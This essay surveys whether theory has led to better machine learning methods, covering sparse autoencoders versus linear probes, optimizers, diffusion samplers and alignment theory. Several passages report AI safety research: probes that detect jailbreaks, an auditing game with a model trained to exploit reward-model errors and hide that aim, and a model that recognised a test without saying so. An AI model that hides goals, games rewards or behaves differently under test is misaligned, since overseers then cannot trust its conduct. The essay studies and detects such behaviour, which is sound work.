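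| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1 active: raw reading | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After bias and ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 active: raw reading | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| After bias and ReLU | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it too weakly, though longer feature directions can correct much of that. When features 1 and 3 are both active, the output contains only feature 2, which was not in the input. If each of the five features is active 5 per cent of the time, two or more are active together on only about 2 per cent of inputs. If each is active 50 per cent of the time, this happens on 81 per cent of inputs, and the network performs better by storing two features accurately than by storing all five poorly.

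The example depends on the ReLU. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) consider two features in one dimension. Any linear method of reading them leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a ReLU recovers almost all of it as the features become rarer.

These experiments show that networks can use superposition, and that they learn to do so through ordinary training when features are sparse. They can't show that language models use superposition, because Elhage and colleagues built the sparsity into the data. The researchers said it was unclear what would carry over to real networks.

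### Deriving the autoencoder

If a layer's activations are sparse sums of many directions, one should be able to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that attempts this. Its encoder turns the activations $h$ into a longer list $z$, whose entries are called latents. Its decoder multiplies each latent by a direction, stored as a column of a matrix $D$, and adds up the results. In the form given by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, with the usual choice of penalty, the loss is

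$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E\Big[\,\|h - b - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|\,\Big].$$

The first term makes the output match the original activations. This alone is not enough to find features, because with more latents than dimensions, infinitely many solutions give a perfect match, including one that copies the neurons. The second term penalizes the total size of the latents, which pushes the autoencoder to use few of them for each input. The columns of $D$ usually have length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty without using fewer latents, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns.

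The hypothesis therefore accounts for both terms and for the large number of latents. But the second term also makes the autoencoder underestimate every feature it finds. If a single feature is present with strength $a$, the loss is $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = a-\lambda/2$. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues fixed this in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) by separating the choice of latents from the estimate of their strength. Another version, TopK, drops the second term and keeps a fixed number of latents for each input.

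Another fault, called absorption, is harder to repair. Suppose the features "starts with S" and "the word 'short'" have directions at right angles. When "short" appears, both features are present with strength 1, and two separate latents incur a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can reproduce the same activations with a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. The loss is therefore lower when the "short" latent absorbs the first letter and the "starts with S" latent stays at zero for this word. This means that a latent at zero doesn't prove that its feature is absent, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to rule out deception.

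The best guarantees in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists from few measurements, are for a method that knows the directions in advance and searches for a sparse combination for each input. According to Shi and colleagues, this method needs a number of dimensions roughly proportional to the number of features active at once, whereas a single linear map needs nearly the square of that number. The guarantees don't cover a sparse autoencoder, because it has to learn the directions and its encoder is normally a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function.

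### From one layer to a commercial model

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to split the 512-neuron layer of a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features. Some responded to DNA sequences, others to legal language or Hebrew text. The features were much easier to understand than the neurons. On a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues got similar results on other small models that year.

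In 2024, Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million latents to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers fixed it at a high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 the same year.

Researchers had applied sparse coding to transformers before "Toy Models of Superposition" appeared, notably Zeyu Yun and colleagues in 2021. So the superposition hypothesis was not strictly necessary to find the method, but it gave researchers a reason to put substantial resources into it, much as Bernstein and Newhouse's work gave people a reason to return to orthogonalized gradients.

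### A contest with linear probes

Striking examples don't establish that a tool is useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had invested a lot in sparse autoencoders, reported trying to use them to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion weights. One can describe this task without mentioning interpretability.

The baseline was a linear probe, which uses labelled examples to fit a single direction in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The competing probes could use only one or a few latents from a sparse autoencoder. Smith and colleagues expected the linear probe to perform better on familiar data because it could fit the data more flexibly. But they thought it would also learn accidental patterns, and that a few meaningful latents would do better on new kinds of request.

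They trained on about 4,000 requests, some with jailbreaks, which are tricks to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. The final test used different datasets and jailbreaks. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request for a dangerous text in capital letters.

The linear probe was almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks, with an AUROC (the chance that it scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one) above 0.999. The best single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents together fitted it and did well on familiar test data, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

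In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same on a wide range of datasets. They tested difficult conditions where they expected sparse autoencoders to help, such as scarce data and wrong labels, but ordinary logistic regression did better on average in each. An earlier study had found a small advantage for sparse autoencoders when the probe used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Most of that advantage disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues let the baseline combine information from the whole prompt too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they had wanted sparse autoencoders to win, and had repeatedly believed misleadingly promising results until they found a strong baseline.

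The results for controlling a model are similar. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test that steered Llama 3.1 to answer in a chosen language. Adding the average difference between two languages' activations scored 84.5, and doing the same with a sparse autoencoder's latents scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain some of the gap.

### Finding the unexpected

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders don't need labelled examples of what to detect, so they are more likely to find something nobody suspected. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated their harmful and harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and realized that only the harmless set contained questions. They cleaned the data before comparing the two methods, so the sparse autoencoder's result also kept the probe from relying on this false clue. However, Kantamneni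 and colleagues could find such problems without a sparse autoencoder, by checking which ordinary texts a linear probe scored highest.

The best-known success is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models and to hide this aim, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth had no access to the weights or the data and failed. The game shows that sparse autoencoders can contribute to a real investigation, but it is hard to say how much they added because the teams combined several methods.

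*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, from physics. It reports that a linear probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the tests for predicting them. But the latents separated two kinds of detector activity that principal component analysis, an older method that also needs no labels, had merged into one component.

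Like arc-gv, the sparse autoencoder was derived from theory and performed worse than an older method, in its case at detecting known things. People have adopted it for exploration, where it has no equally simple rival but success is much harder to measure.

### The training method or the hypothesis?

The linear probe's success supports part of the superposition hypothesis, since a linear probe can detect harmful intent only if some direction in the activations correlates with it. But the probe's success doesn't show whether the network stores more such directions than it has dimensions.

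There is good evidence against the training method. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data made from 128 known directions, where the hypothesis is true by construction. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4 per cent of the directions when it kept 20 latents per input, but only 23.4 per cent when it kept 50. Nobody knows how many latents to keep for a real language model. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the autoencoder's output instead of the original activations, and the AUROC on new jailbreaks fell by 0.04 to 0.05, so the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that this can happen because reconstruction error is an average over everything in the activations, and doesn't measure whether any particular property is still readable.

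In the most worrying experiment, which resembles an ablation, researchers trained sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. According to Shi and colleagues, these autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard measures, including some that test how well a description in words predicts a feature. High scores on those measures are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

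In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped find the original evidence for superposition, challenged the hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The paper argues that InceptionV1's later layers were confusing because of faults in its design, not a shortage of neurons. With newer design features but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Cammarata then varied the network's size 300-fold. Superposition predicts that smaller networks will pack unrelated things together, but these used broader categories instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

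This directly tests the supposed cause, and the result counts against superposition as an explanation of that network. The evidence on language models is less clear. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. But the estimate depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata regards this as natural growth, but a stricter judge might call the neuron polysemantic.

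Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used a more objective measure on a similar model. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in its main layers raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent, so the model depends mostly on a few strong activations. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether it would fire on a passage, though the comparison passages were random text, which is easy to rule out. They also found some neurons that really were polysemantic. Both studies come from Goodfire, an interpretability company. The Information reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

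*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives another reason why neurons may have looked less interpretable than they are. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for two inputs that seem unrelated, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, to the network's running total, so a neuron that served two unrelated features should often add both at once. Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

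Even if neurons are mostly clean, superposition could still exist in the running total they add to. GPT-2 stores 50,257 tokens as vectors with at most 1,600 entries, so if tokens count as features, many must overlap. Smith and colleagues trained their probes on the running total, not on neurons. The findings about neurons therefore weaken the original argument for sparse autoencoders but don't explain why the probes performed better.

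The choice of task probably explains much of that. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested individual neurons as detectors of harmful text, and these too usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. Neurons and sparse autoencoders therefore have the same strengths and weaknesses on these tasks, although only sparse autoencoders depend on superposition.

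### What counts as a feature

Researchers don't agree on what a feature is, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found a network's features. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define features as properties that a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron to. But in Cammarata's experiments, larger networks kept dividing the car neuron into more specific ones, so under this definition the list of features depends on the size of the network.

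In the definition Shi and colleagues use, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a stated kind of decoder can still recover each one to a stated accuracy. This distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, which people often confuse with it, and makes polysemantic neurons weak evidence of superposition. For example, if two features have perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions don't overlap. Researchers can use the definition to test the superposition hypothesis, but they must first find candidate features some other way.

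Others look for the units in the weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits a network's weights into parts, and each input should need only a few of them. In the toy model, the correct parts are the columns of $W$, because deleting a column has little effect when its feature is absent. This ties a feature to what the network computes, not just to what someone can read from its activations. Other proposals allow a feature to be a plane or a curve. Singular learning theory, which studies the shape of the loss around the trained weights, is another approach.

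### From full understanding to practical tools

Researchers originally aimed to break a whole network down into understandable parts. Superposition would make this difficult even with a perfect list of features. In the pentagon, an overlap of 0.31 looks like a connection between two features but is only a side effect of storing them close together. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such false connections a central obstacle to understanding a model as a whole. They had turned to explaining one response at a time mainly to avoid these false connections.

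After the probing results, Smith and colleagues made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the same DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly, using experiments to measure progress. Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and their misbehaviour in real incidents needs investigation.

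Sparse autoencoders are still used, but now as one tool among several. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them valuable and described a new version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. Linear probes need little enough compute for routine monitoring. In July, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the J-lens, which uses activations partway through the network to estimate which words a model is ready to produce. By October, *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) had described a version of the J-lens that was better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

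Another new tool is an autoencoder without sparse latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Used on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model had recognized a test without saying so, and other methods supported the finding. On a benchmark with deliberately misaligned models, AI agents that used the tool did better than the baselines, sometimes without access to the training data. Training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so auditors still have to check them. The method doesn't need the superposition hypothesis, because it assumes nothing about how many directions a network uses or whether they overlap.

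## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The eight cases cover nine working methods because one case covers both Adam and generative adversarial networks. The table has eleven rows because AdaBoost and batch normalization each appear with two explanations. It omits the original explanation of batch normalization because that was proposed with the method. The third column shows roughly how many years passed between the method and the explanation.

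| Working method | Explanation | Years | Derived from it | Outcome | Still believed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | Large margins | 2 | Arc-gv | New method lost | Partly |
| AdaBoost | Descent on a loss | 2 | Gradient boosting | New method adopted | Exact, but leaves low test error unexplained |
| Batch normalization | Smoother loss surface | 3 | Nothing better | Nothing new | Doubtful |
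| Batch normalization | Small residual branches | 5 | Normalizer-free networks | New method lost, after early records | Yes, for the start of training |
| Adam | Error in its convergence proof | 4 | AMSGrad | New method lost | Proved |
| Generative adversarial networks | Divergence gives no useful gradient | 3 | Wasserstein loss, gradient penalty | New method adopted in part | Diagnosis yes, distance no |
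| Ordinary training of wide networks | Scaling decides whether features change | Decades | Hyperparameter transfer | Practice changed | Partly |
| Shampoo | Steepest descent under the spectral norm | 6 | Muon | New method adopted | Algebra yes, cause probably not |
| Voting under noise | Limit on how fast the vote can change | 1 | Robustness certificates | New method adopted, mainly in research | Proved |
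| Learning from human feedback | Formula for the best policy | 3 | Direct preference optimization | New method adopted | Exact under ideal conditions |
| Trained networks | Superposition | – | Sparse autoencoders | Lost at detection, adopted for exploration | Disputed |

Whether an explanation led to a new method doesn't seem to depend on how many years after the original method it appeared. Both explanations of AdaBoost appeared in 1998, and they had opposite results. The step from explanation to new method was usually quick, taking weeks for Muon and about four years for hyperparameter transfer, compared with almost thirty for Carnot's theory and Elder's engines. But an explanation can still lead to a method after five years without one, as with sharpness-aware minimization, described below.

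### Parts that can be replaced

Explanations seem to lead to new methods when they show that some part of an existing method could be chosen differently. In AdaBoost this part was the loss, in Shampoo it was the norm, and in wide networks it was the exponents that set the scale of weights and learning rates. The theorem behind randomized smoothing works with any base classifier, so people could keep substituting better ones. The smoothness account of batch normalization identified no such part, and no better method came from it.

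The pattern has exceptions in both directions. AMSGrad and the normalizer-free networks each replaced a clearly identified part of an existing method but lost out to the original. Direct preference optimization succeeded without setting anything differently, because it rewrites the reward in terms of the policy and so doesn't need a reward model.

The pattern is also easy to see in hindsight, since one can describe almost any new method as an old one with a part changed. It is better evidence when the explanation identifies that part before anyone builds the new method. Gradient boosting meets this standard because the loss is a symbol in the derivation, so anyone can substitute another loss. Arc-gv doesn't, because the margin theory gives no rule for raising margins and Breiman had to invent one.

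It also matters whether the part being replaced was causing trouble. Exponential loss was useless for predicting prices, Shampoo's inverse roots were slow, and reinforcement learning took a lot of computation, but the part of Adam that AMSGrad replaced caused most users no trouble.

### Bounds on error

The margin theory gave an upper limit on test error, but the algorithm designed to improve that limit had higher test error. In *Deep learning theory vs traditional theory of algorithms*, Sanjeev Arora gives a reason to expect this. Arora calls test loss a "ghost" objective because it is unavailable during training, so a theorist has to find a substitute. Measures of a model's size or capacity mean little unless the theorist also knows the path that training takes. Most of the productive explanations in the table concern quantities people can calculate as they work, such as the training loss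 or the share of votes for a class.

Bounds also describe the worst case. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism* (2015) pointed out that real data is highly structured, so the worst case may never occur and algorithms may all do much better than their guarantees. In that case, choosing the algorithm with the best guarantee is no better than guessing. Adam is roughly an example, since it fails on a sequence of losses that most users never encounter.

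Randomized smoothing is the exception because attackers deliberately search for the worst case. A worst-case bound therefore describes the situation the user faces.

### Competitive tests

A trusted test can separate good derivations from bad ones. Breiman's experiments exposed arc-gv's failure within a year of the margin theory's publication, and the speedruns made it hard to attribute Muon's gains to an undertuned baseline. Such tests are not common enough. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) reviewed supervised learning papers from the 2017 NIPS conference, where Rahimi gave the alchemy speech, and concluded that complete arguments for an algorithm's effectiveness were rare.

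However, a fair test covers only one version of an idea. Orthogonal-SGDM did poorly in a fair test, but Muon, another version of gradient orthogonalization, later succeeded.

A test also needs an agreed goal, which sparse autoencoders have when they detect harmful requests but not when people use them for exploration.

### True and false explanations

A wrong explanation can still lead to a useful method. The usual Wasserstein GANs do not measure the Wasserstein distance, and the spectral norm probably isn't why Muon works. A correct explanation can also lead to a method that hardly anyone uses, as happened when Reddi and colleagues showed why Adam can fail to converge and proposed AMSGrad to fix it.

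An explanation of a method can be an exact statement about it, such as the equation showing that AdaBoost performs descent on a loss, or a claim about why it works so well in practice. Gradient boosting, Muon, certificates and direct preference optimization all started from undisputed exact statements. A designer can use such a statement without believing the accompanying claim about why the method works. But an exact statement doesn't guarantee a useful new method, since the theorem about Adam is also exact and didn't lead to one.

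### Selection bias

These patterns come from famous cases, which are a poor sample. Researchers may never publish a method they derived from a theory if it fails. Explanations that led to no new method are also easy to forget, which is probably why the table has only one row of that kind. The table therefore can't show how often theory succeeds.

A proper estimate of how often explanations lead to new methods would require tracking every explanation published in some period. Nobody seems to have done this. The review by Király and colleagues comes closest, but it assessed the evidence that algorithms work, not where they came from.

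One can check the patterns against cases that did not suggest them, such as fast samplers for diffusion models and sharpness-aware minimization. Both are well-known successes, so they can refute a pattern but can't correct the bias towards successful cases.

### Fast samplers for diffusion models

By 2020 researchers had separately developed two successful kinds of diffusion model, the image generators that work by removing noise in many small steps. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, showed that both approximate the same kind of continuous process. Noise gradually enters an image $x$ according to

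$$dx = f(x,t)\,dt + g(t)\,dw,$$

where $f$ and $g$ are fixed functions of the designer's choosing and $dw$ is a tiny random change. A theorem from 1982 gives the equation that runs this process backwards. It needs only one unknown quantity, the score $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, which is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. The networks in both existing methods had already learned to estimate it.

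Song and colleagues also derived an equation with no randomness that produces the same distribution of images at every time $t$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x,t) - \tfrac12\, g(t)^2\,\nabla_x\log p_t(x).$$

Generating an image means solving this equation from the noisy end to the clean end. The steps of the original methods are one way to solve it, and mathematicians have many others.

Some new samplers followed immediately, including one that corrects the image after every step. On one of the two older models, it improved FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 4.98 to 3.62 (lower is better). Correction doubles the computation, but using the same computation for twice as many ordinary steps only gave 4.88. On the other model, FID barely improved, from 3.24 to 3.21.

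The bigger practical problem was speed, since each step requires running a large network. A general-purpose equation solver needed about 60 network evaluations to match 1000 ordinary steps, and it failed with around 10. *DPM-Solver* (2022) traced this failure to a part of the equation that is proportional to $x$. If a quantity grows at a rate equal to its own size, it increases by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, in two units of time. The simplest general-purpose solver, taking one step of that length, multiplies it by 3. This error is avoidable because that part of the equation has an exact solution.

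Suppose the noisy image at time $t$ is $\alpha_t$ times the original plus $\sigma_t$ times random noise, and let $\lambda=\log(\alpha_t/\sigma_t)$. The exact solution from time $s$ to time $t$ is

$$x_t = \frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_s}\,x_s - \alpha_t\int_{\lambda_s}^{\lambda_t} e^{-\lambda}\,\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda)\,d\lambda,$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's estimate of the noise. Only the integral needs approximating. The first-order solver treats $\hat\epsilon$ as constant during a step, and higher-order solvers allow for its changes. The table compares them with general-purpose solvers of the same order, giving the FID on CIFAR-10 by number of network evaluations.

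| Solver | 12 | 24 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, second order | 16.40 | 3.90 | 3.54 |
| DPM-Solver, second order | 5.28 | 3.02 | 2.69 |
| General-purpose, third order | 48.75 | 10.90 | 4.12 |
| DPM-Solver, third order | 6.03 | 2.75 | 2.65 |

Another comparison isolates the effect of solving the first part exactly. A general-purpose third-order solver that also worked in terms of $\lambda$ had an FID of 34.29 with 12 evaluations, but with 48 its FID was 2.69, almost the same as DPM-Solver's. The advantage of the exact solution almost disappears when the steps are short, as expected if it comes from avoiding errors that grow with step length.

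Across several datasets, DPM-Solver was 4 to 16 times faster than the best earlier samplers that need no extra training. This is unusually good evidence because all the samplers use the same trained network, so nobody can undertrain the baseline.

The theory wasn't necessary for DPM-Solver's first-order version, which is identical to DDIM, an earlier sampler derived in a different way. But the higher-order versions depend on the differential equation, and it is hard to see how anyone would have found their coefficients by trial and error.

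*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes two main approaches to fast sampling, one of which is to improve the solver. The other is to train a network to produce an image in a few steps, sometimes by learning the equation's solution directly, so it also draws on the theory. This case fits the pattern of replaceable parts well, since the equation can be solved with different solvers and slow sampling was a common problem.

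### Sharpness-aware minimization

The next case fits less well. Many different settings of a network's weights can give a low training loss, and some of them do much better on new data than others. One explanation, which dates back to at least 1997, is that the better settings lie in flat regions, where moving the weights a little hardly changes the loss. Later work suggested that stochastic gradient descent tends to end up in flat regions, which would explain why networks trained that way generalize.

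Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned this into an optimizer. They started from a bound that holds with high probability:

$$\text{expected loss on new data} \;\le\; \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon) \;+\; h\!\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{\rho^2}\right).$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, $w$ the weights, $\rho$ a chosen distance and $h$ some increasing function. The optimizer is designed to minimize the first term, which is the highest training loss within distance $\rho$ of the weights. Foret and colleagues replaced the second term with an ordinary penalty on large weights, since the exact form of $h$ depends on details of the proof.

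Suppose two minima both have zero loss, but the curvature is 1000 at one and 10 at the other. The highest loss within a distance $\rho=0.05$ is $\tfrac12\times1000\times0.05^2$, or 1.25, at the sharp minimum and 0.0125 at the flat one. The new objective is therefore much lower at the flat minimum.

Searching the whole neighbourhood at every step would take too long, so the algorithm moves a distance $\rho$ straight uphill, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This takes two gradient calculations per step, so Foret and colleagues let ordinary gradient descent train for twice as many passes through the data and reported whichever of its results was better. The method still reduced the test error of a wide residual network from 16.1 to 12.8 per cent on CIFAR-100 and from 2.2 to 1.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. A few months later, the largest normalizer-free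 network was trained with the method and set an ImageNet record.

A bound on error did lead to a better algorithm, more than twenty years after the idea behind it appeared. This is a clear counterexample to the pattern about bounds and to the view that productive explanations lead to new methods quickly. But the algorithm is only loosely connected to the bound. Foret and colleagues dropped extra terms from the full gradient of the new objective for speed, and restoring them made the results worse in an initial test. The method also worked better when each chip found its own uphill direction from its share of the batch, which the theorem does not require. Similarly, Wasserstein GANs produced worse images when their critics followed the theory more accurately.

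Later work also cast doubt on flatness as an explanation for generalization. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied small networks on an artificial task. Each input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the correct answer is the product of the first two numbers. They measured sharpness by adding up the curvature in every direction and compared slightly different network designs.

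In the simplest design, every flattest solution does well on new data once there are enough training examples. With 30 inputs, there are about a billion possible examples, and 100 were enough for sharpness-aware minimization to reach perfect test accuracy. If each hidden unit can also add a constant to its input, some of the flattest solutions memorize the training examples and fail on every other input, and the optimizer fails too. With a simplified form of layer normalization, some of the flattest solutions still do badly on new data, but the optimizer finds one that does well, although Wen and colleagues had expected it to fail. Something besides flatness must have guided it.

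These networks are tiny, and the result does not show what happens in large ones. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves for convex losses that a sharpness-aware method can reach a flat minimum and still do worse on new data than ordinary gradient descent. Sharpness-aware minimization can also end at a minimum that isn't flat. The proofs use specially constructed problems, like the one on which Adam fails, so practitioners may never encounter them.

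As with Muon, doubts about the explanation haven't stopped people from using and developing the method. *Flat-RLVR* (October 2026) adapts it to reinforcement learning for language models, where it is meant to keep training from concentrating too much probability on a few answers.

### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve co-authors took a much broader view of theory in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They argue that a theory is emerging and propose to call it learning mechanics. It would describe the training process mathematically and predict overall quantities, such as the loss, instead of individual weights. They prefer accurate average-case predictions to worst-case bounds, which fits the record of bounds in the table.

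Part of their evidence is that some quantities follow simple laws. Test loss, for example, falls as a power of network size and of the amounts of data and computation. Companies use these laws to divide their computing budgets. But people found the laws by measurement, and no theory can reliably predict the exponents.

A better example of a productive explanation concerns batch size. Practitioners had a rule of thumb that they should double the learning rate when they doubled the batch size. Theorists explained the rule by treating stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to a differential equation with noise. They then extended the analysis to optimizers such as Adam and derived a different rule, in which the learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size, so doubling the batch size multiplies the learning rate by only about 1.4.

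Simon and colleagues call results like these local theories. Each explains a small piece of deep learning. Together they fall far short of explaining a language model, but people can use them now. Simon and colleagues also cite hyperparameter transfer, some optimizers, and methods for tracing a model's output back to its training data as examples.

They admit that this amounts to little so far. Practitioners still train networks with methods that came largely from trial and error, and theory plays little part in their daily work. Their list of open problems includes why Adam and Muon beat plain gradient descent on language models. They also advise newcomers not to add an engineering benefit to a scientific paper just to make it look relevant. This advice is reasonable, but it makes the field harder to judge by its applications.

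### The sceptics

*Quick Paper Review*, an online response, praises the paper as an overview but rejects its main claim. Its central complaint is that learning mechanics has mostly produced more learning mechanics, which explains things people already knew. It accepts hyperparameter transfer as an exception, but argues that people could have found the rules by experiment or with a toy model. It also reports that engineers the reviewer had talked to said academic theories of this kind had not been useful for language models.

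Simon gives a different impression in an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funds his research. He describes hyperparameter transfer as a breakthrough that developers used a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and have since absorbed into how they think about scaling. Both accounts are second-hand, and companies publish too little to show which is more accurate. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because an engineer who uses a scaling rule every day may not think of it as theory.

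In the same interview, Simon says that large labs have teams measuring how one hyperparameter should change with another. When a measured exponent is close to a round number such as 2, a theorist can often find the reason. This supports the sceptics' view that theory follows experiment, but the batch-size rules and DPM-Solver show that a later explanation can still help with the next case.

*Tensor Programs V* does explain its main idea with a small linear network, but a toy model is also theory, so the argument about toy models is less damaging than it sounds. The reviewer's own favourite example of useful work is the toy models of superposition. The reviewer considers them arguably more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading lab uses variants of sparse autoencoders in production. Use in production doesn't show that a tool beats its rivals, and sparse autoencoders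 lost to linear probes at detection. Still, the reviewer has a point about mathematical difficulty, since the derivations of gradient boosting, Muon and direct preference optimization each take about a page. The long calculations behind hyperparameter transfer are the exception.

A broader objection is that theory has contributed little to what AI systems can do. For language models, the cases mostly support this. Muon makes training somewhat faster, hyperparameter transfer reduces the tuning needed, and direct preference optimization reduces the compute needed for one stage of training. These are useful, but none gave language models abilities they would otherwise have lacked. Theory has done more for image generation, where solvers based on the differential equation cut network evaluations from hundreds or thousands to between 10 and 20.

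One commenter on the review argued that if impressive theories of training are of so little use to people building language models, the important structure may lie in the data, and theorists should study that instead. The reviewer doubted that a theory of data would be any more useful. Experiments had already shown in 2016 that the data must matter, because networks can fit completely random labels, from which they can't learn anything general. Simon and colleagues want theories of both training and data, and list a mathematical description of natural data among their open problems.

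## What the record implies for alignment theory

Given this history, some safety researchers expect alignment theory to contribute as little as most machine learning theory has, and they want safety research to work like engineering. Others think safety is the one area where waiting for an explanation after the fact is too dangerous.

### The argument for engineering

Advocates of the engineering approach argue that machine learning advances when people agree on a way to measure success and then tinker. Their main example is computer vision, which researchers in the 1980s treated as applied mathematics, working on geometry and optimization. Much of that work proved unnecessary for recognizing objects, because networks trained on large image collections did better without it. New methods also tend to make techniques designed for old ones obsolete, while datasets last longer. The normalizer-free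 networks became obsolete this way when the field moved to transformers.

Some of these advocates went further and wrote that deep learning theory had produced nothing people could act on. Hyperparameter transfer is a counterexample, although theory has done little for language models.

A related argument is that theorists need experiments to catch their errors early. A chain of reasoning with 20 independent steps, each 95 per cent likely to be right, has only a 36 per cent chance of being right overall. Fields without experiments, such as astronomy before the telescope, tend to divide into schools that never settle their disputes. The argument's proponents want researchers to build small models with deliberate faults, such as a tendency to deceive, so that theorists have something to explain. The cases support them, since Breiman could show that arc-gv did worse than AdaBoost only because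 he could run both.

### The argument for theory

Morgan Rogers, replying online to the engineering argument, objected that its evidence is about capabilities. Mathematical approaches dominated machine learning for decades, until neural networks replaced them because the networks performed better. On this view, the lesson is that provable methods may perform somewhat worse, and safety might justify the loss. Randomized smoothing fits this description, since providing its certificates reduces accuracy on unaltered images. But a company that accepts lower performance may lose customers to one that doesn't.

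Rogers also noted that theorists had described some failures before anyone saw them in a real system. Defenders of mathematical safety work make the same point, and add that the work is cheap and that not all mathematicians could switch to training large models. They also argue that methods that control today's systems may fail on much more intelligent ones. This last argument is the most important, but to act on it, theorists would have to describe systems that nobody can yet test.

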